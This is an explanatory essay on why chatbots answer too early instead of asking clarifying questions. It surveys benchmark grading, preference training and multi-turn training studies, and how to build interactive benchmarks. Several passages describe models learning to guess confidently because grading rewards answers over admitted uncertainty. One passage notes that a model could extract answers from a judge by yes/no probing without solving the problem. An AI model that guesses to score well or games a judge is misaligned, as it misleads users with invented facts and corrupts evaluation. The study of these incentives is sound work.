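Laboratories care about benchmark scores, as Lambert's account of work on about fifty benchmarks suggests. Kalai and colleagues write that developers effectively optimise scores throughout development, including when they select data and algorithms. Most of Kalai's group did the research at OpenAI, which gives their account some weight, but they describe general practice rather than particular decisions.

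They also tested how accuracy scores could discourage a useful change. Four models answered the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. In a second condition, each model wrote two answers to every question and withheld its answer if it judged the two inconsistent. The figures for wrong answers below are accuracy minus a score that subtracts a point for each error.

| Model | Right, % | Right with the check, % | Wrong, % | Wrong with the check, % |
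|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check eliminated about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

Developers don't always choose this way. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini, but o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three-quarters of the questions wrong. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, the later and more cautious model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that evaluations "do not directly cause" invented facts, but that most of them encourage guessing.

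When the instructions set the penalty for an error at 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. They may have learned to guess from training on tests that reward it, or they may overestimate how often they are right.

### Rating one reply at a time

Developers also train chatbots on preferences. In the usual procedure, an annotator reads a conversation and ranks several candidates for the chatbot's next message. A separate reward model learns to predict these rankings, and the developer trains the chatbot to write messages that the reward model scores higher. A more direct method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), trains the chatbot on pairs of ranked messages without a reward model.

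The annotator doesn't see what would happen after each message. A complete answer looks useful immediately, even if it relies on a wrong guess about what the user meant, while a question becomes useful only once the user has replied. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that annotators may therefore prefer complete but presumptuous answers. This is plausible, but a careful annotator can sometimes recognise a good question without seeing the rest of the conversation.

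#### Evidence from older models

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for a direct effect of preference training. They studied three ways people build shared understanding: asking for clarification, asking follow-up questions and acknowledging what the other person said. They took conversations in which one person gave another emotional support, taught them or tried to persuade them, and had models write their own versions of that person's messages. The models they used are now mainly of historical interest.

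In the emotional-support conversations, people asked for clarification in 3% of messages and asked follow-up questions in 28%. GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification and asked follow-up questions in 11%.

To find out why, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, first to imitate example conversations and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of ranked replies. As DPO progressed, the model's use of all three acts agreed less and less with where people had used them.

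This is weaker evidence for the incentive argument than it first appears, because it measures agreement on where to ask, not how often a model asks. Mistral asked for clarification in 0.5% of messages before DPO and 0.9% after it, a difference within the margin of error. The rate was already very low before preference training, so preference training can't have been the original cause. Imitation is a simpler explanation, since the assistant asked any questions in only about 12% of the example conversations.

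The rankings show a bias against questions. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. These rankings are synthetic, so they don't show what human annotators prefer, and the count includes questions of every kind. Shaikh and colleagues also examined Llama models trained on human feedback. The three acts became 12% less frequent on average after DPO and 7% less frequent after PPO, an older method that uses a reward model. Preference training therefore probably made the problem somewhat worse, at least in models of that period.

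#### Rating a question by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi tried a different way of ranking replies to factual questions that may be ambiguous:

1. The model writes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users, each with a different intended answer, reply to each clarifying question.
3. The model gives each user a final answer.
4. The ranking favours whichever first reply gave the most users the answer they wanted. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer ranks higher.

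They compared this method with a reward model that others had trained on more than 3.8 million rankings of single replies. Both methods ranked the same candidate questions. The score, F1, measures how well a model's final answers match the answers the different users wanted.

| Model | No preference training | Single replies ranked | Later answers ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
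| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by later answers clearly worked better, which shows that ratings of single replies are poor at identifying the best question. But because every model in this comparison always asked a question, the result doesn't show whether those ratings make a model ask less often.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could choose between asking and answering. Llama 2 asked a question 12% of the time before this training and 56% after it, and its F1 score rose from 21.3 to 24.3. But the training hardly improved its ability to tell which queries were ambiguous. Its decision to ask or answer matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices that asked equally often.

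#### Rewards for checkable answers

Developers have since added more reinforcement learning with checkable outcomes, in which a program tests the model's final answer and the model learns from the result. This method removes the annotator who sees only one message, but it can train the model on the same grading rule a benchmark uses. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the standard reward for short factual questions as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong or uncertain one. If no user is there to reply, a clarifying question also earns 0.

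Changing the reward for admitting uncertainty changes how often models answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. The model then withheld an answer on 55% of the short factual questions in PopQA, which it had rarely done before. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

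This is good evidence that rewards affect whether models guess. Asking questions is harder to teach than admitting uncertainty, because the model also has to choose a useful question and use the reply.

Reinforcement learning can cover several turns rather than a single reply. An agent that learns from the result of a long task gets credit for evidence it collected along the way, whether by searching or by running a program. It can also get credit for asking questions if its training includes someone who answers them.

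### Training models on whole conversations

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model in this way, using Llama 3.1 8B. Their method rewards each reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation:

1. The model writes a possible reply to the conversation so far.
2. A simulated user with a hidden goal responds, and the two continue for a few turns.
3. A program scores the whole conversation.
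4. Steps 2 and 3 run several times, and the average score becomes the reward for the reply.
5. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

The score for a conversation is

task success − length penalty + interactivity.

The task success score measures, for example, whether the final program works. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to 1. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

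In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides a program immediately, but it also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other reply first asks about the user's preferences. A language model judging helpfulness rated the immediate program higher. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. When the reward also included the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher, because the user's answers led to a correct program.

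#### Does looking ahead make the difference?

The interactivity rating directly rewards asking relevant questions, so a model could learn to ask them even if they never improved the result. Wu and colleagues partly address this by testing a version with the same three components but without simulating future turns. On document editing, that version did worse on text quality, length and interactivity than the versions that looked ahead, so looking ahead contributed something beyond the reward for interactivity.

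They then took a model trained only on coding conversations and tested it on Abg-CoQA, a set of ambiguous and clear questions about passages of text, to see whether its habit of asking questions would carry over to a new kind of task.

| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions, % | Asked about clear questions, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 9.6 |
| CollabLLM | 52.8 | 27.7 |

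Training more than tripled how often Llama asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. It also nearly tripled how often Llama asked unnecessarily, but the gap between the two rates widened from 7 to 25 points, so the model also became better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how much an unnecessary question bothers the user.

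#### The trial with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also tested their model with 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Each participant wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants chosen at random: the original Llama, Llama with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants didn't know which assistant they had.

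CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original Llama. Of its users, 57% gave their document one of the highest ratings, compared with 39% for the original model. People spent the most time with the version of Llama instructed to ask questions, about 6% more than with the original, based on the published differences. One participant complained that this version "asked me the same questions over and over".

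Users evidently liked an assistant that asked good questions, so people probably don't dislike questions in general, although some CollabLLM users complained about having to repeat information. But each conversation had to last at least eight turns, so nobody could leave after a good first answer. People who want a quick answer might respond differently. The trial also had no assistant trained on single replies, so the benefit of looking ahead can't be separated from that of the rest of the training.

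#### Rewarding only the questions that help

A reward can also be based on the information a question provides. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, presented at ICML 2026, rewards agents for questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and make the agents' later tool use more reliable. The agents completed more tasks with very few extra exchanges.

An informative reply may still not change what the agent should do, as with the swimmer's time of day. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind MT-InfoSeek) therefore evaluates a question by how much it improves the result.

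The value of asking a question can be measured directly during training. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, the agent continues several times after asking a particular question and several times without being made to ask it. The difference between the two average results is the question's value of information for the current agent. The agent can still ask its own questions in the second case, so a question gets no credit if the agent would have done equally well without being made to ask it. If the agent can't yet use the answer properly, the question has little value, but that value may rise as the agent improves.

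With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings that Huang and colleagues tested. It led the best alternative by 13.2 points on a travel task, its largest lead, and by 6.5 points on a test of judging whether a request lacks information. A small separate program suggests questions while the agent works. Even without this program, the trained agent performed better than the original model, so the training had changed the agent itself.

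Adding questions without regard to the task is risky. CLAM, one of the comparison methods, raised the travel score from 27% to 46% without retraining the model, but lowered the score on another task in the same collection from 49% to 20%.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, use more detailed criteria for the reward. Their test, AskBench, turns ordinary question-and-answer pairs into conversations with a list of points the model has to address. Some requests lack information, and others contain a false premise that the model should correct. Training with a reward based on these points improved accuracy, made the model address more of them and shortened the interactions. The gains carried over to subjects not covered in training.

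These experiments show that rewards can make a model ask more often and, in some cases, ask better questions. But a change in training can fix a problem that had some other cause, so the experiments don't establish that commercial models ask too little because their original training lacked such rewards.

### How often chatbots ask real users

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, and in 45% they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

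Shaikh and colleagues report that chatbots were a third as likely to seek clarification as their users, who did so in 6% of their messages. Users and assistants have different roles, so a better comparison is with people acting as assistants. In MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations with human assistants, the assistants also sought clarification in only 2% of their messages.

That match is somewhat misleading in the other direction, because Shaikh and colleagues count follow-up questions separately. They define clarification as settling what someone meant, and a follow-up as seeking additional information. Asking what time someone wants a restaurant table would probably count as a follow-up, although it obtains a missing fact. Users made 1.7 times as many follow-ups as the human assistants in MultiWOZ, and almost 16 times as many as the chatbots in the chatbot conversations.

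The chatbots therefore asked for less information than human assistants, but the tasks may explain part of the difference. An assistant needs to know the time to book a table, but a chatbot can write a story without asking anything. There is some evidence that misunderstandings were hard to clear up. In WildChat, 12% of user messages corrected or reworded something, but this rose to 30% for messages that followed another correction or rewording. An early question might have prevented some of these exchanges, or the requests might have been difficult.

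#### Other reasons for answering early

Models may also fail to ask because they don't notice what is missing, which was often true of Wen and colleagues' research agents. In such cases, more credit for asking won't help much unless training also teaches the model to find what is missing.

The harness matters as well. In AM-BENCH, one harness roughly tripled how often the same models asked, with no change to their training.

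Companies have commercial reasons to prefer agents that don't ask questions. If someone gives an agent an hour of work and returns to find that it stopped after two minutes to ask a question, they have lost most of the hour. An agent that can finish without help is easier to sell, even if it sometimes does the wrong task. This pressure would lead to the same behaviour as single-turn scoring, so early answers alone don't show which is responsible.

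A company that wants people to spend more time with its chatbot has a reason to reward long conversations, but a chatbot can prolong a conversation and still answer too early. For example, it could guess which city a user means, recommend a car park there, and then offer to plan the rest of the day. The offer may lead to another turn, but the chatbot still hasn't asked which city the user meant.

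The incentive argument is therefore about premature answers, not short conversations. A goal of keeping users engaged would weaken the argument only if it led models to ask more questions before answering. The WildChat and Bing Chat records show little sign of that, since the chatbots seldom asked questions of any kind, but the records come from early commercial models and newer products may behave differently. None of the training experiments above tested time spent chatting as a goal, and CollabLLM's reward penalised length.

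#### What developers say they want

Developers' stated aims don't match right-or-wrong grading. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague because it leaves open how much worse a wrong answer is. The three categories also leave out the main advantage of a clarifying question, which is that it can lead to a correct answer later. Anthropic goes further and says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

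These statements are evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that developers reward only immediate answers. But they describe intentions, and a model can learn different behavior if most of its training tasks already include all the information it needs or have no user to answer questions.

### How much of the causal chain is known

The claim about scoring follows from arithmetic, and it holds for most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. That rewards can change how often a model guesses or asks is also well established. The claim that benchmark scores and ratings of single replies caused the behaviour of the chatbots people use is less well supported, because developers rarely publish the rewards they use and the best evidence about preference training comes from small models several years old.

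A direct test of whether training rewards discourage questions would train two copies of a current model on the same incomplete tasks, with a simulated user who answers questions from only one copy. Real users would then be randomly assigned to one of the two copies. If both copies asked questions equally often, rewards would be an unlikely explanation for models answering without asking. CollabLLM's trial used real people and random assignment, but it compared the trained model with the original, not with a copy trained on single replies.

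The progress on HiL-Bench during 2026 is also inconclusive. Developers may have started to reward useful questions, or stronger models may be better at noticing when something is missing. Rewards are probably one reason that models answer too early, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the main one.

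## Building tasks and scores that require interaction

A test can have a simulated user, a search tool and a limit of twenty turns and still measure mostly what the model knew at the start. The position paper *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines interaction strictly. What the model encounters next must depend partly on what it did earlier, and that dependence must matter to how the model is judged. MT-Bench doesn't meet this definition because its second message is the same however the model replied to the first.

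Xuan and colleagues recommend long runs with tools and simulated people only where interaction is part of the ability that the score is supposed to measure, because such runs are expensive and hard to reproduce. Their paper is an argument without experiments, so evidence on what goes wrong has to come from the tests that people have built.

### Can a model answer without asking?

The first check is to make the model answer immediately and see how well it does. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into consultations. The model sees the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and a simulated patient holds the rest of the record. In one case, a 40-year-old woman has trouble sleeping, a poor appetite and tiredness, and the model has to choose one of four drugs. It learns about her weight loss and her drinking only if it asks.

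The older model GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 55.8% of cases with the whole patient record, 45.6% with only the opening information, and 36.7% with only the question and the answer options. When Li and colleagues gave it the opening information and let it ask questions, it chose correctly in 42.2% of cases. The option of asking questions therefore made the model less accurate, but a tester who had published only the 42.2% might have taken it for modest skill at questioning.

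GPT-3.5's questions did collect helpful facts, but the model used them badly. When the researchers deleted repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a plain paragraph, accuracy rose to 2.3 points above the score for answering at once.

Stronger models make the problem worse, because they can guess more from the opening. Huang and colleagues, who built MT-InfoSeek, ran Qwen3-30B on the MediQ cases without any questions:

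| Set of cases | Opening information only, % | Whole record, % |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD (dermatology) | 69 | 91 |
| MedQA, development set | 60 | 88 |
| MedQA, test set | 58 | 86 |

Asking questions can add at most 22 to 28 points here. The rest of the score comes from medical knowledge, hints in the options and luck. If the model knew the answer in 44% of the MedQA test cases and picked one of four options at random in the others, it would score 58%, with 14 of those points coming from luck.

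A tester who is stuck with such cases can at least report the share of the gap that questions close:

(score with questions − score without) / (score with the whole record − score without).

A model whose score rose from 58% to 72% on the MedQA test set would have closed half of its gap. Both ends of the gap must be measured on the same model, because a model that knows more medicine starts with a higher score.

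#### Puzzles that nobody can guess

At the other extreme, *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 46 situation puzzles, which are short stories that make no sense until one learns a hidden fact. In one, a rude child knocks a man over outside a primary school and taunts him, and the man is delighted. The hidden fact is that the child asked which class he was in, and the man, who was nearly 30, was pleased to look so young.

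The model has 20 rounds to explain a story. In each round it can submit an explanation or ask a question, which a judge model answers with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". All six models scored 0% when they had to explain the story immediately. With 20 rounds, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30.4% of the stories, GPT-5-mini 17.4% and Qwen3-Max 4.3%.

This baseline score is much closer to zero than MediQ's, partly because a model has to write an explanation and can't guess by picking a letter. The baseline also allowed only one submission, while a model in the main test could continue after being told its explanation was wrong. A fairer baseline would allow twenty explanations and no questions. The score would probably still be close to zero, given how odd the explanations are.

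Scores above a low floor can still be hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 17.4% with five rounds to 30.4% with twenty, so the extra questions helped it, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max hardly changed. Accuracy alone can't show whether those two models asked poor questions or asked good ones but lacked the imagination to put the replies together.

A third task by Yue and colleagues shows that interaction can add little to a respectable score. The model rebuilds a web page from a short description and may ask 20 yes-or-no questions about the original. Grok 4.1 Fast gained the most, from 53.2 points after one round to 57.1 after twenty, so it had 93% of its final score after the first round.

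### Versions that share an opening message

Finding puzzles that nobody can guess takes a lot of work. A more general solution is to write several versions of a task with the same opening message but different hidden answers, as in MT-InfoSeek's task families.

The guarantee is simple to prove. Suppose a family has m versions, each with a different right answer. A model that answers without asking has seen the same message in all of them, so it gives the i-th answer with the same probability pᵢ whichever version it is in. Its average score is

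(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m,

and since the probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the average can't exceed 1/m. This holds however much the model knows and even if it has memorised the benchmark's most common answers. A converted exam could use the same device if someone wrote a second patient with the same age, sex and complaint but a different disease.

Protection against guessing is uneven in practice. Huang and colleagues use 600 logic problems, each with one version whose answer is true and one whose answer is false, so a model that asks no questions can't be expected to score above 50%. Their 2,956 ordinary arithmetic problems have only one version each, so this limit doesn't apply, though a missing number is hard to guess anyway.

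Families of test items catch models that answer too early. Catching a model that always asks questions requires control items, which are requests that already contain all the information needed to answer. QuestBench includes some, but RegretBench and the logic problems in MT-InfoSeek don't.

The best control is the same task with the missing facts filled in. It shows whether the model asks needless questions and whether it can solve the task when it has all the facts. Without the second check, a tester can't tell whether a model failed because it didn't ask or because it would have got the answer wrong even with the facts.

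### What should the interactive score be compared with?

Asking questions takes time and tokens, and a model could use those tokens for something else. Yue and colleagues tried to account for this in a test with 52 mathematics problems that experts selected from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. In the interactive condition, the model has 20 rounds with a judge that has a worked solution. The model can either ask whether an intermediate claim is true or submit an answer.

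For comparison, the model also makes k independent attempts and gets credit if any of them is right. The researchers chose k for each model so that the attempts together used about as many tokens as an interactive run. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, used 3,750 tokens per interactive run and 687 per attempt, so it got five attempts. Grok 4.1 Fast solved 76.9% of the problems interactively, and GPT-5-mini solved 73.1%. Scores from repeated attempts were roughly 20 to 50% lower across the six models, and the paper concludes that repeated sampling can underestimate models' capabilities.

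The judge has the solution, so its answers can give away a key step. One printed example concerns a list of n different whole numbers between −k and k. Each day one may replace two numbers x and y with x + y and −x − y, and the task is to count the starting lists that can never become all zeros. The model proposes several wrong conditions, which the judge rejects. In its sixth question, the model asks whether a list can become all zeros exactly when it contains a 0 or a pair of opposite numbers. The judge confirms this, and only a short counting step remains.

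That condition is central to the problem, and proving it takes up most of the reference solution, but the model got it confirmed without having to prove it. An independent attempt gets no such confirmation, so the two setups differ in the information available as well as in how the model uses its tokens. The difference in information could be large, since nineteen yes-or-no replies can distinguish over half a million possible answers. If the judge accepted questions such as whether the answer is above 500, a model could find some numerical answers without doing any mathematics.

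The token matching is also weaker than it looks. For Grok, k came out as 1, so the test compared up to 20 rounds of feedback with a single attempt. Grok's attempts at these problems averaged 209 tokens, so few that the count almost certainly leaves out hidden reasoning. If so, a model that reasons afresh before each question would have used far more computation in the interactive condition. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that they count only the player's tokens, not the judge's.

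The experiment shows that models can make good use of someone who checks their steps. To measure the skill of asking separately, a tester could give one model the questions and replies from a second model's run on the same problem. Both models would then have the same number of verdicts from the judge, but only the second would have chosen what to ask about.

#### One token budget, more or fewer turns

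*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparison that avoids the problem. Two copies of a model play cooperative games in which each holds private information. In one game, the first player sees a photograph and the second has to pick it out of six. In another, each player sees a position from the same chess match, and they have to work out which came earlier. Each player may write 128 tokens in total, whether the conversation is split into 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns.

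With two turns, one player summarises its information and the other answers. With sixteen turns, each player sends eight messages of 16 tokens. The private information and the total message length are the same in every condition. Players with more turns could send the two-turn summary in pieces, so in principle more turns can never hurt. More turns should help if the players can use replies to decide what to mention next.

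Models mostly did not do better with more turns. On questions about pairs of images, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning scored 61.5% with two turns and 58.8% with sixteen. Without reasoning, it improved from 53.2% to 59.3%. In both games about picking out an image, every model did worse with more turns. The main reason was that models stopped early. In the photograph game, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of the sixteen available turns on average, despite instructions not to finish until it was sure.

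Eisenstein and colleagues tested models on a game in which each player has a table of people, and the players have to find the one person who appears in both. Scores rose steeply with the number of turns because more turns meant more guesses. With sixteen turns, a trivial strategy that proposes a random row each turn beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. Without that baseline, the rise in scores would have looked like the result of skilled conversation.

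Pairs of people did better on a similar photograph task, succeeding 86 to 91% of the time with only about 60 words between them per conversation. The comparison is rough because they had twelve wrong images to rule out, but they also spoke aloud, had no word limit and always had a matching image.

The result doesn't necessarily contradict MT-InfoSeek, where models often obtained more of what they needed when they spread the same number of questions over more turns, because the two tests limit different things. In MT-InfoSeek, each question counts as one, whatever its length, and the oracle replies in full. In MT-PingEval, words are limited, both players have to decide what to volunteer, and a greeting leaves less room for information. Extra turns probably help when the model only has to pick the next item from a list, and help less when it has to run a conversation. The five models in the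 main experiment are now old, though some newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends.

### Who answers the questions?

A program is the safest source of replies. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 14 dialogue games in 30 languages. A program runs each game, checks every move against the rules and calculates the score from the final state, so nobody has to write reference answers in each language. The drawback is that the program is rigid and ends a game early if a model's reply breaks the required format.

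For tasks that need ordinary language, limiting a simulated person to a fixed set of facts is a compromise. In MediQ, when a simulated patient answered freely from a medical record, the record supported only 55.9% of its statements. Telling the patient to stick to the record raised this to 62.8%. Li and colleagues raised it to 89.1% by splitting the record into single facts and letting the patient reply only by selecting from them. Some of the earlier failures were harmless, such as a bare "yes" where the measure required a full statement, but others were inferences the patient had made up.

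Even when a language model only has to choose the fact that matches a question, it sometimes chooses the wrong one. Huang and colleagues checked 200 replies from the model that answers medical questions in MT-InfoSeek and found clear mismatches in 7%. When asked what type of hair loss a patient had, the model gave the reply to a question about how long the hair loss had lasted. Such errors favour models that ask vague questions, because they receive facts they didn't specifically ask for.

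Such errors matter less if the tested model often fails for other reasons. In Twenty Questions, the same researchers checked replies from GPT-5-mini against two other models and found an error rate of 0.1% on the questions where those two agreed on a definite answer. Of 111 games, 110 contained no detectable error, yet the player lost 72% of them, so the oracle's errors can't explain those losses.

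Language models that grade the final result can distort scores far more. In the web-page task, Grok scored 57.2 with one vision model as describer and judge, and 31.3 with another. That gap of about 26 points is more than six times what Grok gained from twenty rounds of questions. Yue and colleagues report that the order of the models stayed broadly the same, so such a judge may be good enough for ranking models, but an individual score means little unless the judge is named.

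### Limits, costs and repeated runs

A limit on the number of questions changes what a test measures. If the limit is high and asking carries no penalty, a model can ask about everything, and its score shows little about how well it chooses questions. If the limit equals the number of facts needed, one unlucky question makes the model fail. Reporting results at several limits avoids picking one, as with the puzzle scores at five and twenty rounds.

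The penalty for a wrong answer matters just as much. In the situation puzzles, a wrong explanation uses up one of twenty rounds, so an early guess is penalized little more than a question and may even be a sensible way to get information. In MT-PingEval, a guess ends the game, so guessing too early is a serious mistake. The instructions should make clear to the model which rule applies.

Most interactive benchmarks apply the same penalty to every query. Huang and colleagues list this among their limitations, since a doctor's queries range from a quick question to an invasive procedure. Penalties needn't be exact to be useful. If the penalty for a blood test is five times that for a question, a model loses extra points when it orders the test first and a question would have been enough. Equal penalties would hide that mistake.

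With only 46 puzzles, the scores are less precise than they seem. Gemini solved 14 (30.4%), but allowing for chance, its true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. GPT-5-mini solved eight, which gives a range of about 9% to 31%, so it isn't certain that Gemini is better.

Running each task again helps only up to a point. With n tasks and r runs of each, the variance of the average score is

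B/n + W/(n·r),

where B measures how much tasks differ in difficulty and W how much results vary between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on half of the tasks and 20% of the time on the others, so that B is 0.09 and W is 0.16. One run of 50 tasks gives a standard error of 7.1 points. Five runs of each lower it to 4.9, and a single run of 100 tasks to 5.0. Writing 50 more tasks is thus about as good as 200 more conversations.

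Repeated runs also show how reliable a model is, which extra tasks can't do. Laban and colleagues needed ten runs per problem to find that models in split conversations lost more reliability than capability. Xuan and colleagues ask testers to report variation across users, environments and starting conditions as well as across runs. They also want testers to publish the stopping rules, the permitted actions and the software around the model, which strongly affected scores in the earlier game and coding tests.

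### Reporting the search apart from the answer

Xuan and colleagues sorted existing interactive benchmarks by what they record and what they score. Most scored final success, and few measured whether a model recovers from a mistake. Testers often store a full record of the conversation and then reduce it to a pass or a fail.

For information-seeking tasks, the most useful measure to add is final sufficiency, which requires a known set of relevant facts. MediQ doesn't list the facts each case requires, so it uses accuracy and the number of questions instead. These are weak substitutes because a model with more medical knowledge can score higher on both without asking anything useful.

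Combining the measures into one number loses information. Hakimov and colleagues multiply the share of games a model finishes by the quality of its play in those games. A model that finishes every game with a quality of 50 gets the same total as one that finishes half of them perfectly, although the second may only need help with formatting. They also publish both parts, so readers can tell these cases apart. Xuan and colleagues likewise recommend reporting success, conduct and risk separately, so that readers can see if a model with a high success rate deleted a file.

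### Do interactive scores add anything?

A test that passes all these checks could still be redundant if single-turn scores already predicted its results. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. For benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68. Part of this correlation comes from the age of the models. A model from 2019 scores lower than one from 2025 on almost anything, so tests that cover many years of models will correlate with each other.

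Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in benchmark scores that general ability doesn't explain. One dimension, general ability, captured about half the variation in scores. A second, which was only borderline significant, separated agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models from 2024 and 2025 did especially well on this second dimension, hence the title. This is slight evidence that acting in an environment is partly a separate skill, or at least one that a company can choose to train.

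Direct comparisons with interactive tests are scarce. Hakimov and colleagues compared the ranking of models from their dialogue games with four other rankings. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree on the order of as many pairs of models as they disagree on.

| Compared with | Kendall's tau | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (people vote for the better reply) | 0.60 | 8 of 10 |
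| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.40 | 7 of 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.20 | 6 of 10 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 0.00 | 5 of 10 |

The comparison covers only five models, which is too few to show whether the games measure something the exams miss. Two random rankings of five models would agree at least as well as those in the first row about 12% of the time. All four figures are consistent with either no relation or a strong one. If the last row is right, a single number may not be enough to measure interaction, because BrowseComp is itself a test of gathering evidence over many steps.

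The clearest evidence comes from *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026), which compared how models handle single requests with how they handle the same requests at the end of a longer conversation. For ten chat models measured against a fixed reference model, the two scores correlate at 0.99, so the single requests alone would have been enough to rank those models.

They then compared each model's replies with its own replies to the single requests. A score of 50% means the conversation made no difference. Nine of the ten models scored below 50%, from 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B to 48.5% for Qwen 3 32B. These losses correlate only weakly with the single-turn scores, at about 0.26, which is within the range of chance for ten models. Total scores can therefore correlate very highly even when models have a specific weakness that the totals don't reveal.

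Training can also change multi-turn performance without much effect on single-turn performance. When Graf and colleagues added 20,000 artificial conversations to a small model's preference training, its score against itself rose from 35.0% to 44.2%, while its single-turn chat score rose from 42.8 to 44.7. However, all their requests were complete, so the study concerns how models cope with earlier conversation, not how they ask questions.

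Models' rankings also vary from one interactive skill to another. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) ranked 22 models on six aspects of long conversations. All six rankings correlated positively with one another, but the ranking for keeping track of changing requirements correlated at only 0.47 to 0.64 with four of the others.

A better check would ask whether two interactive tests agree with each other beyond what single-turn scores predict. If x and y are the interactive scores and z the single-turn score, the partial correlation is

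(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose two interactive tests each correlate at 0.7 with the single-turn score. If they also correlate at 0.7 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for the single-turn score is 0.41, so they share something that the single-turn test doesn't measure. If they correlate at 0.5 with each other, the partial correlation is 0.02, and whatever each adds is either specific to that test or noise. Five or ten models would give too rough an estimate to use, so this analysis needs several dozen, preferably released within a year of one another.

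Until someone does this, the case for interactive tests rests on examples such as HiL-Bench, where models that scored almost equally on database tasks with all the necessary information differed widely when they had to ask for some of it. Such examples prove that single-turn scores can miss large differences, but they don't show how often this happens. A developer choosing between an old model and a new one will usually get the right answer from either kind of test.

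### A small test in full

One person could run a test built from the earlier museum example. On weekdays, tickets cost £5 for under-18s and £10 for adults. At weekends, they cost £7 for people who live in the town and £12 for everyone else. The model's prompt contains these prices and the question "What will my ticket cost?"

The test measures whether a model asks for the facts that determine an answer and stops asking once it has them. It doesn't measure how well the model words its questions.

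A program generates 40 price lists of this form, varying the places, amounts and conditions so that there is nothing to memorise. Each list has four prices, and there are three requests for each price. One states nothing about the visitor, one states only the day, and one states everything needed. This gives 480 conversations. Within each list, the four requests that state nothing are identical, as are the two for each day, so a model that never asks questions can average at most 25% on requests that state nothing and 50% on those that state only the day.

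The model asks questions by picking from a menu of six facts: the day, the visitor's age, home town, arrival time, method of payment and number of earlier visits. A program replies from a hidden record. The model can ask up to four questions, one per turn, and its first answer is final. The instructions explain all of this and the scoring, and mention that some requests are already complete.

A right price earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and each question subtracts 0.05. The table shows the average score some simple strategies would earn.

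| Strategy | Nothing stated | Day stated | Everything stated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
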